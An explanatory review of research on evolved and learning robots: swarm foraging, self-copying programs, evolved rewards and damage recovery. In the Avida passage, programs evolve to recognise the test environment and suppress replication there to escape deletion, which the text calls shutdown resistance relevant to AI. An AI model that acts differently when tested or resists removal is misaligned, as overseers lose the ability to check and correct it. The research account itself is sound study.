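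The trials on physical robots used this second set-up. Up to 20 e-pucks, each about 7 cm across, drove around an arena of 280 by 230 cm. In the run that Bredeche and colleagues describe most fully, 19 robots came to gather near the sun. When an experimenter moved it to the other end, the number of active robots fell to 14, then rose to 18 as the robots found the new place. Because the group was so small, the researchers gave a random genome, as a safeguard, to any robot that had been inactive for five generations. These trials show that mEDEA can select for meeting other robots on real hardware, but the evidence that it selects for finding energy comes from simulation.

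### Swarms with real batteries

*Collective Energy Foraging of Robot Swarms and Robot Organisms* (Kernbach, 2011) describes groups of up to 50 small robots that had to find real power. A full battery lasted about an hour and a quarter, and a full recharge took about an hour and a half. Engineers wrote the recharging rules, so the robots' self-preservation was designed.

Above 3.2 volts, a robot compared the priority of its task with how far its battery had run down. With a task priority of 0.6 and a discharge level of 0.7, for example, it would go to recharge. Below 3.2 volts, it dropped its task and had three to five minutes to find a charger. Below 3.05 volts, it stopped and needed a person's help. A robot could leave the charger when its battery was 80 to 85 per cent full, to make room for another.

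Since charging took about as long as working, a robot could spend at most half its time on useful work. A robot on its own managed 45 to 48 per cent. In swarms, the figure ranged from 18 per cent for mostly hand-coded strategies to 33 per cent for strategies modelled on animals. Robots crowded round the chargers, and some with plenty of charge blocked others that were nearly flat. In one experiment, several robots ran flat near the chargers and formed a barrier across the arena. The robots behind it could not recharge, however good their individual rules were. Kernbach proposed that the trapped robots join together into a larger body that could step over the barrier.

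### When lasting and spreading conflict

A robot survives if it stays powered, and a genome spreads if more robots come to carry it. The two usually go together in mEDEA, because a robot that has run out of power cannot broadcast its genome. In *Surviving the Tragedy of Commons*, Montanier and Bredeche built a case where they can diverge.

Their 100 simulated robots shared 800 food items, each holding up to 50 units of energy. A robot's controller decided how much of an item to eat, and the item grew back sooner if the robot ate less:

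delay = (energy eaten / 50) × maximum delay

Suppose the maximum delay is 200 steps and a robot has room in its battery for all 50 units. If it eats everything, the food is gone for 200 steps. If it eats only 20 units, the food returns after 80 steps, but the robot gives up 30 units it could have stored. Montanier and Bredeche measured altruism by this forgone energy.

When food grew back quickly, the robots left very little of it uneaten. Once the maximum regrowth delay reached 100 steps, they regularly left some, and they still did so in harsher arenas where fewer of them stayed active. Hamilton's rule, which Waibel and colleagues tested, offers a possible explanation. Offspring genomes differ only slightly from their parents', so the robot that benefits from the regrown food often has a genome closely related to that of the robot that left it.

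The researchers then strengthened this effect by making each robot favour stored genomes similar to the one it had just deleted, instead of picking one at random. The robots left roughly twice as much energy uncollected and fewer of them stayed active, so selection was now spreading behaviour that made it harder for robots to keep running.

Even with random picking, evolution did not settle on the behaviour that kept the most robots alive. When Montanier and Bredeche moved a population from a harsh arena to a milder one, the robots ate more for a short time, and during that time a larger number stayed active. Over the following generations they went back to leaving food, and the number of active robots fell again. The researchers could not fully explain why the better survivors failed to take over. Their measure is also limited because it counts the energy that robots passed up, not the number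 of robots that ran out of energy as a result.

### Fifty robots on a board of light

In mEDEA, a robot without a genome needs only one donor to start again. *Robots as models of evolving systems* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2022) used 50 physical robots that each needed two donors and could use up the resource they lived on.

The arena was a square board of coloured lights, 4.16 m on each side. Red, green and blue light stood for three kinds of food. An overhead camera tracked the robots, and a computer dimmed the board beneath each one to represent eating. After a robot left, the light slowly recovered. Each robot therefore darkened the area around it, creating a brightness gradient that drove it away.

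Each robot had a genome of six bytes, with two copies of a gene for each colour. One bit in each gene determined whether it was dominant, meaning active, or recessive. The other seven bits gave a sensitivity from 0 to 127. The robot's overall response to red was

R = (f₁v₁ + f₂v₂) / (2 × 127)

where v₁ and v₂ are the two sensitivities, and each f is 1 for a dominant gene and 0 for a recessive one. Green and blue worked the same way. The robot's velocity was then

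V = (Vmax / 3) × (R × red slope + G × green slope + B × blue slope)

A robot with two dominant red genes at full value has an R of 1. If one of them becomes recessive, R falls to 0.5 and the robot moves towards brighter red light at half the speed.

A robot that could not escape from a dark patch died, meaning it stopped and lost its genome. A robot whose genes were all recessive could not respond to any light, and died after five seconds unless a mutation activated a gene. When a live robot met a dead one, it copied half of its own genome into the dead robot. After a second donation from a different robot, the dead robot restarted with a mixture of the two halves. One robot that Wang and colleagues followed received its halves two and seven minutes after it died, lived until minute 31, and made nine donations in the period they recorded.

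Genes also mutated faster where light of their colour was dim. A robot stuck in the dark with low sensitivity was therefore more likely to gain higher sensitivity and get out, while a robot in bright light tended to keep its genes.

The researchers tried three landscapes, each with a range of basic mutation rates:

- **Constant white light.** At certain mutation rates the population came close to extinction. A simple mathematical model had predicted this. When mutation is slow, robots with good genes keep them, and when it is very fast, a bad gene often changes back before its carrier dies. In between, mutations spoil good genes faster than they repair bad ones.
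- **A circle of light that changed from red to green to blue at regular intervals.** The dangerous range of mutation rates widened. A robust population needed both mutation and gene exchange.
- **Patches of colour that changed at random in place and time.** This was the hardest landscape to survive, and the dangerous range became much wider. With the settings Wang and colleagues used, the population did best with the basic mutation rate at zero.

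Wang and colleagues also measured genetic diversity, using the formula that Mitri and colleagues had used for uncertainty about food, −Σ p ln p, where each p is the share of robots responding to one of the seven possible combinations of colours. The result is zero if all the robots respond only to green, for example, and about 1.95 if all seven combinations are equally common. Diversity hardly changed over time in the constant and regular landscapes but fell in the random one, and populations that ended with less diversity survived less well. Wang and colleagues present low diversity as a danger to the population, but poor survival could also cause low diversity, because a population that has shrunk to a few robots loses variety by chance.

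Most of the robots' protective behaviour was programmed in advance. The builders fixed how a robot detected a slope in brightness and moved along it. They also programmed the donations to dead robots, which the researchers describe as a form of altruism. Evolution could change only which colours a robot responded to and how strongly, so the robots did not evolve the habit of moving towards food. The experiment is better evidence about populations, since it shows how a group whose members all seek food can still die out if its surroundings change unpredictably.

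### Sixty thousand agents and no reward

A population of fifty robots can die out through bad luck alone. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations with more than 60,000 agents on a grid of over a million cells. Each agent had its own neural network, with between 10,000 and 25,000 parameters and no memory. It needed water, energy and "biomass", which made up its body. An agent that had collected enough of these could produce a child, giving it some of its own resources and a slightly mutated copy of its network. There was no reward, and agents eventually died of old age, so a network could persist only through offspring.

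In the first experiment, the agents lived beside a beach. Those on land soon died for lack of water, while those in the water multiplied. Some then wandered ashore, could not find their way back, and died, leaving their biomass on land. In one run where the agents had no compass, the water lost biomass this way until the population died out after about 185,000 steps.

Agents with a compass showing which of four directions they faced often evolved to walk inland, eat the biomass and return to the water. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining, and count it as having begun when the biomass on land drops at least 10 per cent from its peak. Across five world sizes, mining appeared in 17 of 20 runs with a compass and in one of 20 without. Populations died out in four of the runs with a compass and 16 of those without.

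The size of the world also mattered. With a compass, mining appeared in every run on grids of at least 256 by 256 cells, but in only two of four runs at 64 by 64. A larger set of 192 runs compared worlds of 512 by 512 and 128 by 128 cells. In the larger world, mining began at about six times the rate and extinction occurred at about one twenty-fifth the rate.

The researchers tested whether a large world is equivalent to many small worlds side by side, with more chances for one of them to succeed. They compared four large worlds with 16 medium and 64 small ones, keeping the total area and the total number of starting agents the same. Mining appeared in all the large worlds and 15 of the medium ones, but was unreliable in the small ones. The researchers suggest that more mutations arise in a larger population, and that a locally successful type takes longer to spread across a large world,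 which preserves variety. Larger populations were also less likely to die out in the mEDEA simulations.

The agents evolved mining in all four runs on an island, where walking straight east or west always leads to water, but in only two of four runs around a lake, where no such simple rule works. Like Floreano's homing robots, these agents seem to have evolved a response suited to one place.

In a second experiment, the agents lived in open water and could attack. An attack killed everything in the nine cells in front of the attacker, which could then eat what the dead had been carrying. Some agents could see the seven-by-seven patch of cells around them. On the 512 by 512 grid, populations with vision averaged about 16,300 agents, compared with 7,300 for blind ones. The sighted agents moved less and ate more. They attacked in 1.5 per cent of their actions, a third as often as the blind agents,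 and killed about 75 others per 100 attacks, compared with 38 for the blind agents.

Bejjani and colleagues take this as a sign of specialized predation, but kills per attack is a poor measure of aim. Blind agents sometimes gathered in dense clusters, where an attack in any direction was likely to hit something, and in smaller worlds some blind populations killed more per attack than sighted ones. The agents evolved to use an attack that the designers had given to all of them and had made worthwhile, since killing could provide food. When the designers halved the attack's damage in another set of runs, agents attacked much less and populations grew.

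### Programs that copy themselves

Bejjani and colleagues name Tierra and Avida among the forerunners of their work. In both, short computer programs copy themselves and evolve. Each program needs processor time and memory rather than a charged battery, and it has to make copies before something deletes it.

The ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a system of self-copying computer programs, in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). He started it with one program of 80 instructions in a block of memory. Copying errors produced variants, and when the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, mostly the oldest and those that made errors. Ray did not score the programs, but shorter ones soon spread because they took less time to copy. Among them were parasites of 45 instructions that had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbouring program's copying code instead.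 Parasites could not reproduce on their own, as their ancestor could, but they spread as long as there were hosts nearby.

Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown developed in the 1990s, gives each program its own virtual processor. Experimenters can reward programs for doing calculations by giving them extra processing time, which lets them copy themselves faster. Ofria once wanted to stop the programs from evolving faster replication so that he could study other effects of mutation, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), a collection of researchers' anecdotes by Lehman, Clune and colleagues. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, ran the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent.

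Replication rates held steady for a while, then began to rise again. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that programs had evolved which stopped replicating when they received them. These programs passed the test and went back to copying themselves quickly in the main population. When he changed the test inputs to match the normal, random ones, programs evolved that performed the speed-enhancing calculations only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still gain speed afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the main population and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors had.

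A mutation just had to make copying depend on an input that happened to occur only in the test, so these programs did not need to represent the test or its purpose. Floreano and Mondada's homing robots could do nothing to postpone the end of their trials, but in Avida a program's behaviour affected whether the system deleted it, and selection favoured behaviour that prevented deletion. This is literally shutdown resistance. It evolved under a rule that a person had written to decide which programs could keep copying themselves, and a breeder scenario for AI would depend on that kind of control.

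## Evolving robots that can learn when their world changes

Floreano's homing robot kept driving to the lamp after he had moved it away from the charger, because its inherited connections could not change during its life. Later generations adjusted, but only after earlier robots had run out of power. To cope with a change during its own lifetime, a robot needs a way to change its behaviour as it runs.

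### When learning is worth its cost

Learning can adapt a robot to changes that come too fast for evolution, and it has more information to work with. Evolution uses one number per life, the fitness score, while a robot's sensors deliver new readings several times a second. Nolfi and Floreano (1999), in *Learning and Evolution*, weigh these advantages against several drawbacks. A robot performs badly while it is still learning, and it may damage itself beyond repair before it has learned enough. It may also learn the wrong thing or never have the experience it needs.

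Suppose a storeroom robot makes N trips to its charger in its working life, and the probability that the charger is in the corner specified by its genome is p. If the robot always drives to that corner, it makes pN successful trips on average. A robot that has to learn the location wastes its first k trips and succeeds on the rest. Learning does better when

p < 1 − k/N

If learning takes 10 of a robot's 100 trips, it is worthwhile unless the charger is in the inherited place more than 90 per cent of the time. If the robot lasts only 20 trips, the threshold drops to 50 per cent. This calculation leaves out the worst case, in which the robot's battery runs out on a wasted trip and it can't make any more trips.

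Because learning takes time, evolution may replace it with inborn behaviour, which is part of the Baldwin effect. Nolfi and Floreano explain this with a 1987 model by Hinton and Nowlan, in which a network has 20 possible connections and gains an advantage only if all 20 are right. Each gene sets a connection as present or absent, or leaves it open to trial and error. A random genome with no open genes has about one chance in a million of being right. With ten genes right and ten open, the network has 1,024 combinations to search, and with 15 right and five open it has 32. Networks with more connections set correctly by their genes therefore find the answer sooner and leave more copies of their genomes.

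Learning can also become more important as robots evolve. In *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2021), robots' bodies evolved along with their controllers, and the gap between inherited and learned performance grew over the generations. New bodies kept appearing, so inherited controllers may often have fit them poorly, which would have kept learning useful.

### Bright walls and dark walls

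In *Learning to Adapt to Changing Environments in Evolving Neural Networks*, Nolfi and Parisi (1996) evolved controllers for a Khepera robot that had to find a target, a 2 cm circle on the floor of a 60 by 20 cm arena. The robot could not sense the target, so it had to explore the floor efficiently. The walls could be dark or bright, and the genome could not specify in advance which kind a robot would meet.

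Bright walls reflected six times as much light as dark ones, so the robot's infrared sensors detected them from 6 cm away instead of about 1 cm. Near dark walls, a robot had to respond to the first faint reading. The same rule near bright walls would have kept it in a strip about 8 cm wide down the middle of the arena.

The network had four sensor inputs and four outputs. Two outputs drove the wheels, and the other two produced target values for them. After each step, a standard learning rule called the delta rule adjusted the connections to the wheels:

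change in strength = learning rate × (target − wheel output) × sensor reading

The genome specified the starting strength of every connection, but only those leading to the wheels changed during the robot's life. The robot learned without an outside teacher. Its target movements depended on inherited connections and current sensor readings, so they could differ between the two arenas. In the best robots, average sensor activation was 0.11 near dark walls and 0.24 near bright ones.

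The learning robots did better over their lives than robots evolved without learning, but they did worse before they had learned anything. They had therefore not simply inherited a good general strategy for learning to refine. Nolfi and Parisi tested the inherited parts separately. When they randomized the starting strengths of the connections to the wheels, the robots explored badly all their lives, even though their outputs moved closer to the targets. When they randomized the connections that produced the targets, learning destroyed whatever ability the robots had at birth. Sending the targets straight to the wheels also made performance worse.

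From birth, the learning robots also moved in a way that made their sensor readings differ more between the two arenas than those of non-learning robots did, which gave the learning rule a clearer difference to work with. Nolfi and Parisi describe these inherited traits together as a predisposition to learn. However, both kinds of wall had been present during evolution, so the experiment does not show how the robots would have managed in an unfamiliar arena.

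A robot can also benefit from learning something that its score does not reward. Nolfi and Floreano describe an earlier simulation in which a computer copied the agents that ate the most food, while each agent learned only to predict its next sensor readings. As the agents learned to predict, they also found more food, and populations that learned ate more than populations that did not. Harvey suggested that the learning was only undoing damage from mutation, because almost any training tends to pull disturbed connections back past their old values. Nolfi tested this by training agents from a population that had evolved without learning to make the same predictions. Mutation had disturbed their connections in the same way, but they got worse at finding food. This supports the view that evolution had favoured starting connections from which learning to predict also improved foraging.

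### Inheriting the rules of change

Nolfi and Parisi chose the learning rule themselves. Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen (2003), in *Evolving Adaptive Neural Networks with and without Adaptive Synapses*, distinguish networks that use a general learning method from networks whose learning mechanism evolves. Floreano and Urzelai (2000), in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, took the second approach. Each robot began with small random connection strengths, and its genome specified only whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory, which rule changed its strength, and how fast. Evolution could not make learned connection strengths inborn because the genome could not store them.

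The four available rules were versions of Hebb's rule, which strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. If x is the activity of the sending neuron, y that of the receiving neuron, and w the current strength, the simplest version is

Δw = (1 − w) × x × y

Every 100 milliseconds, the controller multiplied Δw by the inherited learning rate and added the result to the connection's old strength. A connection with a strength of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.3 rises to 0.44 when both neurons are fully active. The factor (1 − w) keeps the strength from exceeding 1. The other three rules could also weaken a connection, for example when the receiving neuron was active and the sending one was not.

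Floreano and Urzelai tested the method on a Khepera robot with a simple camera. The robot had to drive to a black area to switch on a light, then cross the arena and stay on a grey area under the lamp. Its score was the share of its 50-second life that it spent on the grey area with the light on. Switching on the light did not add to the score by itself. A robot that an experimenter steered by hand scored about 0.75.

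The best robots with changing connections scored about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for the best with fixed, inherited connections. They also took only about 40 generations to match the fixed robots' best score, which the fixed robots needed more than 100 generations to reach. Random jitter in the connections gave scores of only 0.1 to 0.2, so variation alone does not explain the advantage.

However, the two groups of controllers also differed in genome length. The changing controllers had a genome of 60 bits, with one set of instructions for each of 12 neurons, while the fixed controllers needed 720 bits to specify 144 connections. Part of the advantage could come from having a shorter genome to search. Fixed connections did not work with the short genome, because every connection into a neuron then had the same strength. In another experiment, Floreano and Urzelai put both kinds of instruction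 in the genome, with one bit per neuron to choose between them. The share of neurons with changing connections rose over the generations, which suggests that the advantage did not come only from how the researchers set up the two groups.

In *Evolution of Adaptive Synapses* (2001), Urzelai and Floreano examined what the changes in connection strength did. They froze one robot's connections at random values, at full strength, and at the average strengths recorded during a successful run. The robot failed the task every time. When they instead froze the connections at their strengths from early in a run, the robot drove towards the stripe marking the switch when the light was off. With the strengths from just after it had switched on the light, it ignored the stripe and headed for the lamp once the light was on.

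The two researchers avoided calling this learning because they had no evidence that the robots gained lasting knowledge or could learn a different task. The attraction to the stripe disappeared once the robot had used the switch. A robot can also change its behaviour without changing its connections. Nolfi and Floreano cite work by Yamauchi and Beer, whose recurrent networks had fixed connections but appeared to learn by reinforcement because their neurons' activity retained information over time.

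The evolved rules for changing connections also helped in conditions the robots had not evolved in. Urzelai and Floreano stopped the evolution and moved the robots from white-walled arenas to grey and black ones. Robots with changing connections scored somewhat lower but still completed the task, while those with fixed connections got stuck against the walls. When the researchers rearranged the switch and the lamp, average scores fell by about 25 per cent with changing connections and 65 per cent with fixed ones. Controllers with changing connections also worked on the Koala, a six-wheeled robot that is much larger than the Khepera and has different infrared sensors.

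### Choosing food on the energy-neutral line

Steyven, Hart and Paechter (2017), in *An Investigation of Environmental Influence on the Benefits of Adaptation Mechanisms*, tested learning in a simulated swarm whose robots, unlike those in the light-switching task, had to find energy to keep running. The 100 robots ran a version of mEDEA that favoured genomes whose carriers had a better energy balance than their neighbours. Tokens of one colour supplied energy, and tokens of the other colour removed 400 units, four fifths of a robot's starting supply. In some runs the colours swapped roles every 5,000 or 15,000 steps. A genome controlled a robot for at most 2,500 steps, so the robot could encounter at most one swap during that time.

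The researchers first had to decide how much food to provide. With too much, robots survive whatever they do, and with too little, they die before useful behaviour evolves. Steyven and colleagues ran the evolutionary algorithm with many combinations of token number and value, recording how much energy the robots gained or lost. The energy-neutral line joins the combinations at which gains and losses balance. The researchers picked three points on it:

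- 300 tokens of each colour, with good ones worth 1,150 units
- 625 of each, with good ones worth 625
- 1,150 of each, with good ones worth 425

A robot's network received a signal when a sensor detected a token. To let it treat the colours differently, the robot multiplied the signal by a number between −1 and 1 for that colour. Learning changed this multiplier according to the energy the tokens supplied:

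change = sign × (learning rate − colour's share of tokens eaten) × (token's energy / range of token energies so far)

If good tokens are worth 625 and bad ones −400, and a robot eats equal numbers of each, a learning rate of 1.02 and a positive sign raise the good colour's multiplier by about 0.32 and lower the bad colour's by about 0.20. The sign evolved too, because a network could evolve to approach tokens with either high or low multipliers.

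The baseline robots used a multiplier of 1 for both colours and could not tell them apart. Steyven and colleagues compared them with three alternatives. In the arena with the most tokens, the median share of good tokens among those collected near the end was:

| Source of the colour preference | No swaps | Swap every 5,000 steps | Swap every 15,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited, fixed for life | 56.6% | 49.9% | 49.8% |
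| Random at first, then learned | 50.0% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| Inherited, then adjusted by learning | 57.1% | 51.9% | 51.2% |

An inherited colour preference worked well while the colours kept their roles, but after a swap it led robots to the wrong tokens until evolution reversed it. Robots that learned from a random starting value never beat the baseline, apparently because they learned too slowly to correct a bad one. In the changing arenas, only robots that combined inheritance with learning beat the baseline, and even they failed to when there were just 300 tokens of each colour. The benefit was also small, since half the tokens collected by a robot choosing at random would be good.

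Steyven and colleagues conclude that many small opportunities to learn are better than a few large ones. But the arenas also differed in how much a robot lost by ignoring colour. A robot that ate one token of each colour gained only 25 units in the arena with the most tokens, but 750 in the arena with the fewest. Selection for telling the colours apart may have been stronger where tokens were plentiful. *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms* (2023) evolved simulated foragers' movement together with their rules for learning the value of food, and related the best rule to the structure of the network and to how much the environment varied.

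### The Cyber Rodents and their evolved rewards

Steyven and colleagues built energy into the learning rule to define whether a token was good or bad. In reinforcement learning, the reward function defines what is good or bad, and evolution can shape that function too.

Kenji Doya and Eiji Uchibe set up the Cyber Rodent project to study learning and evolution in robots that had to keep themselves charged and reproduce. Doya calls self-preservation and self-reproduction the defining features of life. The robots were 22 cm long and had two wheels, infrared proximity sensors and a camera with an all-round view. They recharged from battery packs on the floor and reproduced in software by exchanging genomes through infrared ports.

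Offering a robot a reward does not guarantee that it will keep itself running. When a reporter visited the laboratory for MIT Technology Review's *i rodent*, some robots were looking for batteries while another sat still. Doya called that robot lazy because it would not spend energy to get a reward. Sitting still saves energy in the short run, but the robot never replaces the energy it uses.

In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2011) used evolution to shape how robots learn. They had only a few robots, so each one hosted a group of virtual agents that took turns controlling it. During its life, an agent learned basic survival behaviours by reinforcement learning. Over the generations, evolution adjusted how agents chose between these behaviours, what gave them reward, and learning settings such as how quickly they learned and how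 much weight they gave to later rewards.

The agents reproduced by exchanging genomes when they met, without a central computer ranking them. An agent with more energy at that moment was more likely to leave offspring. Elfwing and colleagues compared this method with ordinary centralized selection in simulation, then transferred the evolved solutions to two real robots. According to *Adaptive Systems Group*, a page from OIST, the Okinawa institute where Doya works, the result shows that reward functions that help survival and reproduction can evolve in such a population.

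For example, one genome might give reward for catching a battery, and another for turning in circles. Both robots may learn equally well, but the first learns to catch batteries and has plenty of charge when it meets a partner, while the second learns to turn in circles and runs low. The battery reward then spreads, although nobody has compared the two reward functions or decided that batteries are good.

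A later simulation, *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), also separates inherited rewards from learned behaviour. Each agent's genome holds weights that determine how much reward it gets from food, its own actions and what it senses. The agent learns by reinforcement to collect as much of that reward as it can. It dies if its energy falls below zero, and may die earlier, with a probability that depends on its age and energy. An agent can therefore collect plenty of reward and still die early, which makes it less likely to pass on its reward weights.

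OIST's *Look Who's Evolving Now* reports a later Cyber Rodent experiment in which two mating strategies, called Forager and Tracker, persisted together as the population evolved. The population reproduced best with a certain mixture of the two.

### When selection stops

An evolved reward for batteries involves two of the routes to self-preservation. The reward spreads through the population because robots that have it stay charged, which is selected self-preservation. Within one lifetime, a robot learns to seek batteries because they bring reward, which is rewarded self-preservation. If the experimenter stops copying genomes, the existing robots keep their reward functions and can keep learning from them. Urzelai and Floreano's tests support a more limited version of this point, since their robots' connections kept adjusting to new conditions after evolution had ended.

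Learning can change how a robot gets its reward, but not what it finds rewarding. A robot rewarded for collecting batteries may learn to find them in a new place if someone moves them. The same reward should still lead it to collect batteries after someone connects it to mains power and it no longer needs them. An experimenter could test this by ending selection, supplying unlimited power, and starting new robots with the evolved reward but no learned behaviour. If they still learned to seek batteries, the preference would have persisted without helping them survive. That preference alone would not make a robot resist being switched off, because the reward depends on batteries and the robot may never have learned to connect them with the switch.

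An engineer who bases a reward on battery charge knows what the robot is rewarded for, but researchers have to read an evolved reward from the genome and test it to find out. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes that evolution can also gradually make learning less dependent on explicit reward. A mutation lets some other information affect the learning process, and selection keeps the resulting bias if it helps. As these biases accumulate, an animal or machine can learn useful behaviour with less reward to guide it. Someone checking such a machine for self-preservation could then find no reward for staying charged, even though the machine had inherited a strong tendency to learn to keep itself charged.

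## Robots that recover from damage and unfamiliar ground

A robot that loses part of a leg still has a controller that sends commands suited to its undamaged body. Relearning to walk by ordinary trial and error can take hours, and each failed attempt risks a fall. Engineers have shortened the process by having the robot work out how its body has changed, by giving it a large stock of gaits to try, and by training controllers that adjust as the robot walks.

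### A robot that infers its own shape

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson reported on a four-legged robot that started without a description of its body. It had eight motorized joints, a sensor on each joint and two tilt sensors. Its software assumed that the body had eight limb segments joined in some flat arrangement, and had to work out the arrangement.

The robot made a random movement and recorded how far its body tilted. The software then produced 15 models, each a small physics simulation of a possible body, that roughly accounted for the reading. For its next movement, the robot chose the one for which the models' predictions differed most. If one model predicts a tilt of 5 degrees when a certain joint bends and another predicts 20, bending that joint and measuring the tilt gives evidence against at least one of them.

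After 16 movements, the software used the most accurate model to search for a sequence of joint movements that carried the simulated body forward. The robot then performed that sequence. The search needed the model to calculate the distance travelled, because the robot's tilt sensors could not measure it.

This method found the correct arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 experiments, compared with seven and eight for two versions that used random movements. The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg and let the robot start again from its best earlier model. On average, its estimate of the shortened leg's length was off by 2.2 cm, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 cm for the versions with random movements. It then used the corrected model to find a new way of moving forward. At this stage, the software could change only the sizes of the limbs, so it could not represent a jammed joint.

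Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover could not try hundreds of thousands of movements, because it might "damage itself further or fall off a cliff". Out of this caution, the designers kept the number of movements low. Their robot chose each movement for the information it would provide, without estimating the danger.

### A map of 13,000 gaits

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a six-legged robot that adapts to damage without diagnosing it. The robot had 18 motors and a depth camera for estimating its speed, and 36 numbers defined each gait. Before any damage occurred, a computer simulated the intact robot and built a map of different ways to walk.

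A gait's place on the map depends on the share of time that each leg spends on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. The robot has six legs, so the map has 15,625 places. The computer repeatedly picked a stored gait, changed some of its numbers at random and simulated the result. It kept the new gait if its place on the map was empty or held a slower one. After 40 million rounds, which took about two weeks, the map contained roughly 13,000 gaits. Even a slow gait can be useful after damage. For example, one that hardly uses the middle left leg is useful when that leg is missing.

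When the robot's performance drops by more than a set amount, it starts to test gaits from the map. It always picks the one with the highest value of

predicted distance + 0.05 × uncertainty

where distance means metres covered in five seconds. The second term gives a small advantage to kinds of gait the robot has not yet tried. At first the predictions come straight from the simulation. After one test, the prediction for any other gait becomes, ignoring measurement noise,

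its simulated distance + similarity × (measured distance − simulated distance of the tested gait)

Similarity is 1 for identical gaits and falls towards 0 as the patterns of leg use differ more. Later tests combine in a similar way.

Suppose a map holds only three gaits, with simulated distances of 1.50 m for A, 1.45 m for B and 1.20 m for C. The damaged robot tries A first and covers 0.30 m, which is 1.20 m less than predicted. B uses the legs much as A does, with a similarity of 0.75, so its prediction drops by 0.90 m to 0.55 m. C has a similarity of 0.05, so its prediction drops by 0.06 m to 1.14 m. Adding the uncertainty term gives 0.58 for B and 1.19 for C, so the robot tries C next. The robot stops searching once a tested gait reaches 90 per cent of the best prediction on the map, so it stops if C covers 1.10 m.

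Cully and colleagues tested the real robot with one leg shortened by half, one leg unpowered, one leg missing and two legs missing. Across these types of damage, the median recovery took 66 seconds and eight tests. The robot then walked at a median of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, depending on the damage, compared with about 0.04 using a standard hand-designed gait. It adjusted to a makeshift leg repair in 29 seconds. The search reached its limit of 20 tests in only two of 240 experiments, which included tests of the intact and repaired robot. The researchers also gave a robot arm 14 faults, such as a joint stuck at 45 degrees, and it usually learned to reach a bin again in less than 30 seconds.

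The robot's recovery depended mostly on the map. When the researchers ran the same kind of search directly on the 36 numbers, it found no working gait. But the map came from a simulation of an undamaged robot, and *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) notes that such methods often depend on the damaged robot still behaving somewhat like the simulation. It says self-modelling can handle larger changes but needs more data. The 2006 robot needed little data because its designers had narrowed down the possible bodies beforehand.

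A robot working far from people can't rely on someone to carry it back to the start between tests. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) addresses recovery without such resets.

### Adjusting while walking

A robot on slippery ground may have less than a second to respond, which is too little time to run a series of tests. In *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a controller that doesn't need such tests.

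The researchers trained the robot in simulation, in two phases. In the first, a network learned to walk by reinforcement learning while the simulator varied the friction, load, motor strength and terrain. The simulator described these conditions with 17 numbers, which a second network compressed into eight for the walking network to use. A real robot has no access to the 17 numbers, so in the second phase the researchers trained a third network to estimate the eight compressed numbers from the last half second of movements and commands. For example, if a foot moves further than commanded, the ground may be slippery.

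In simulated tests, the robot succeeded 73.5 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent with the estimating network switched off and 76.2 per cent when given the true conditions. The researchers then put the controller, unchanged, on a real 12 kg robot. It carried loads of up to its own weight. It walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70 per cent of trials, although its training had included no stairs. With plastic wrapped around its feet, it crossed an oily sheet in 90 per cent of runs. In one run, some of the network's estimates changed when the robot began to slip and stayed changed after it regained its rhythm, which suggests that the network was tracking the slippery surface and not just the stumble.

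Kumar and colleagues varied motor strength by only 10 per cent during training and never removed a leg, so their results concern unfamiliar ground and heavy loads more than injury. *LocoFormer* (2025) extends the approach to changes in the body by training a single controller on many different bodies, with frequent disturbances and a memory that carries over from one attempt to the next. Its developers report that the controller ran without further training on four robots it had not encountered, the Unitree G1, H1, Go2 and Go2-W, and adapted within seconds. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, the robot tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back and walked on the other three legs after two to three seconds, although the training had included no three-legged robots. In another test, they cut the robot's lower legs.

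The memory matters most for bodies that fall almost at once, because a single attempt may be too short to learn from, and the controller can use its memory of earlier falls on later attempts. The developers also ran the controller on such a body, which had two legs, no ankle motors and a single point of support.

### Bodies made of separate legs

Most legged robots have one battery and one computer, so a broken torso disables every leg. In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) built robots from modules that can each move alone. Each module is two rods joined by a ball that holds a motor, a battery, sensors and a small computer. One module can roll at 0.46 metres per second or jump 37 cm. People bolt several together to make a larger robot.

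The researchers tested resistance to damage on a four-legged robot made of five modules, one of which served as its spine. They first trained separate controllers for the complete robot and for versions with one limb, both hind limbs or all four limbs removed. They then trained a single network to reproduce the movements of all these controllers. The network uses the last 60 time steps, about three seconds, to predict the next motor commands. It is not told which modules are missing. It still sends commands to them and receives their sensor readings, so it has to infer what still works from how the body responds.

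The intact robot moved 5 per cent faster with the new controller than with the original. The researchers then cut the physical robot down to four modules, three modules and finally one, and it still moved each time. The averages they report for these cases come from simulation, where the new controller travelled further than the original in all three. The network had trained on the same combinations of missing limbs, so only the exact place of each cut was new, although Yu and colleagues call these injuries previously unseen. Harder simulations removed combinations absent from training, such as two diagonally opposite limbs, or left dead modules attached, and the new controller still almost always beat the original.

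The robot could keep moving after losing most of its body, but it still depended on a remote computer. Although each module carries its own computer, the researchers ran the controllers on the remote one, which communicated with the robot by Wi-Fi.

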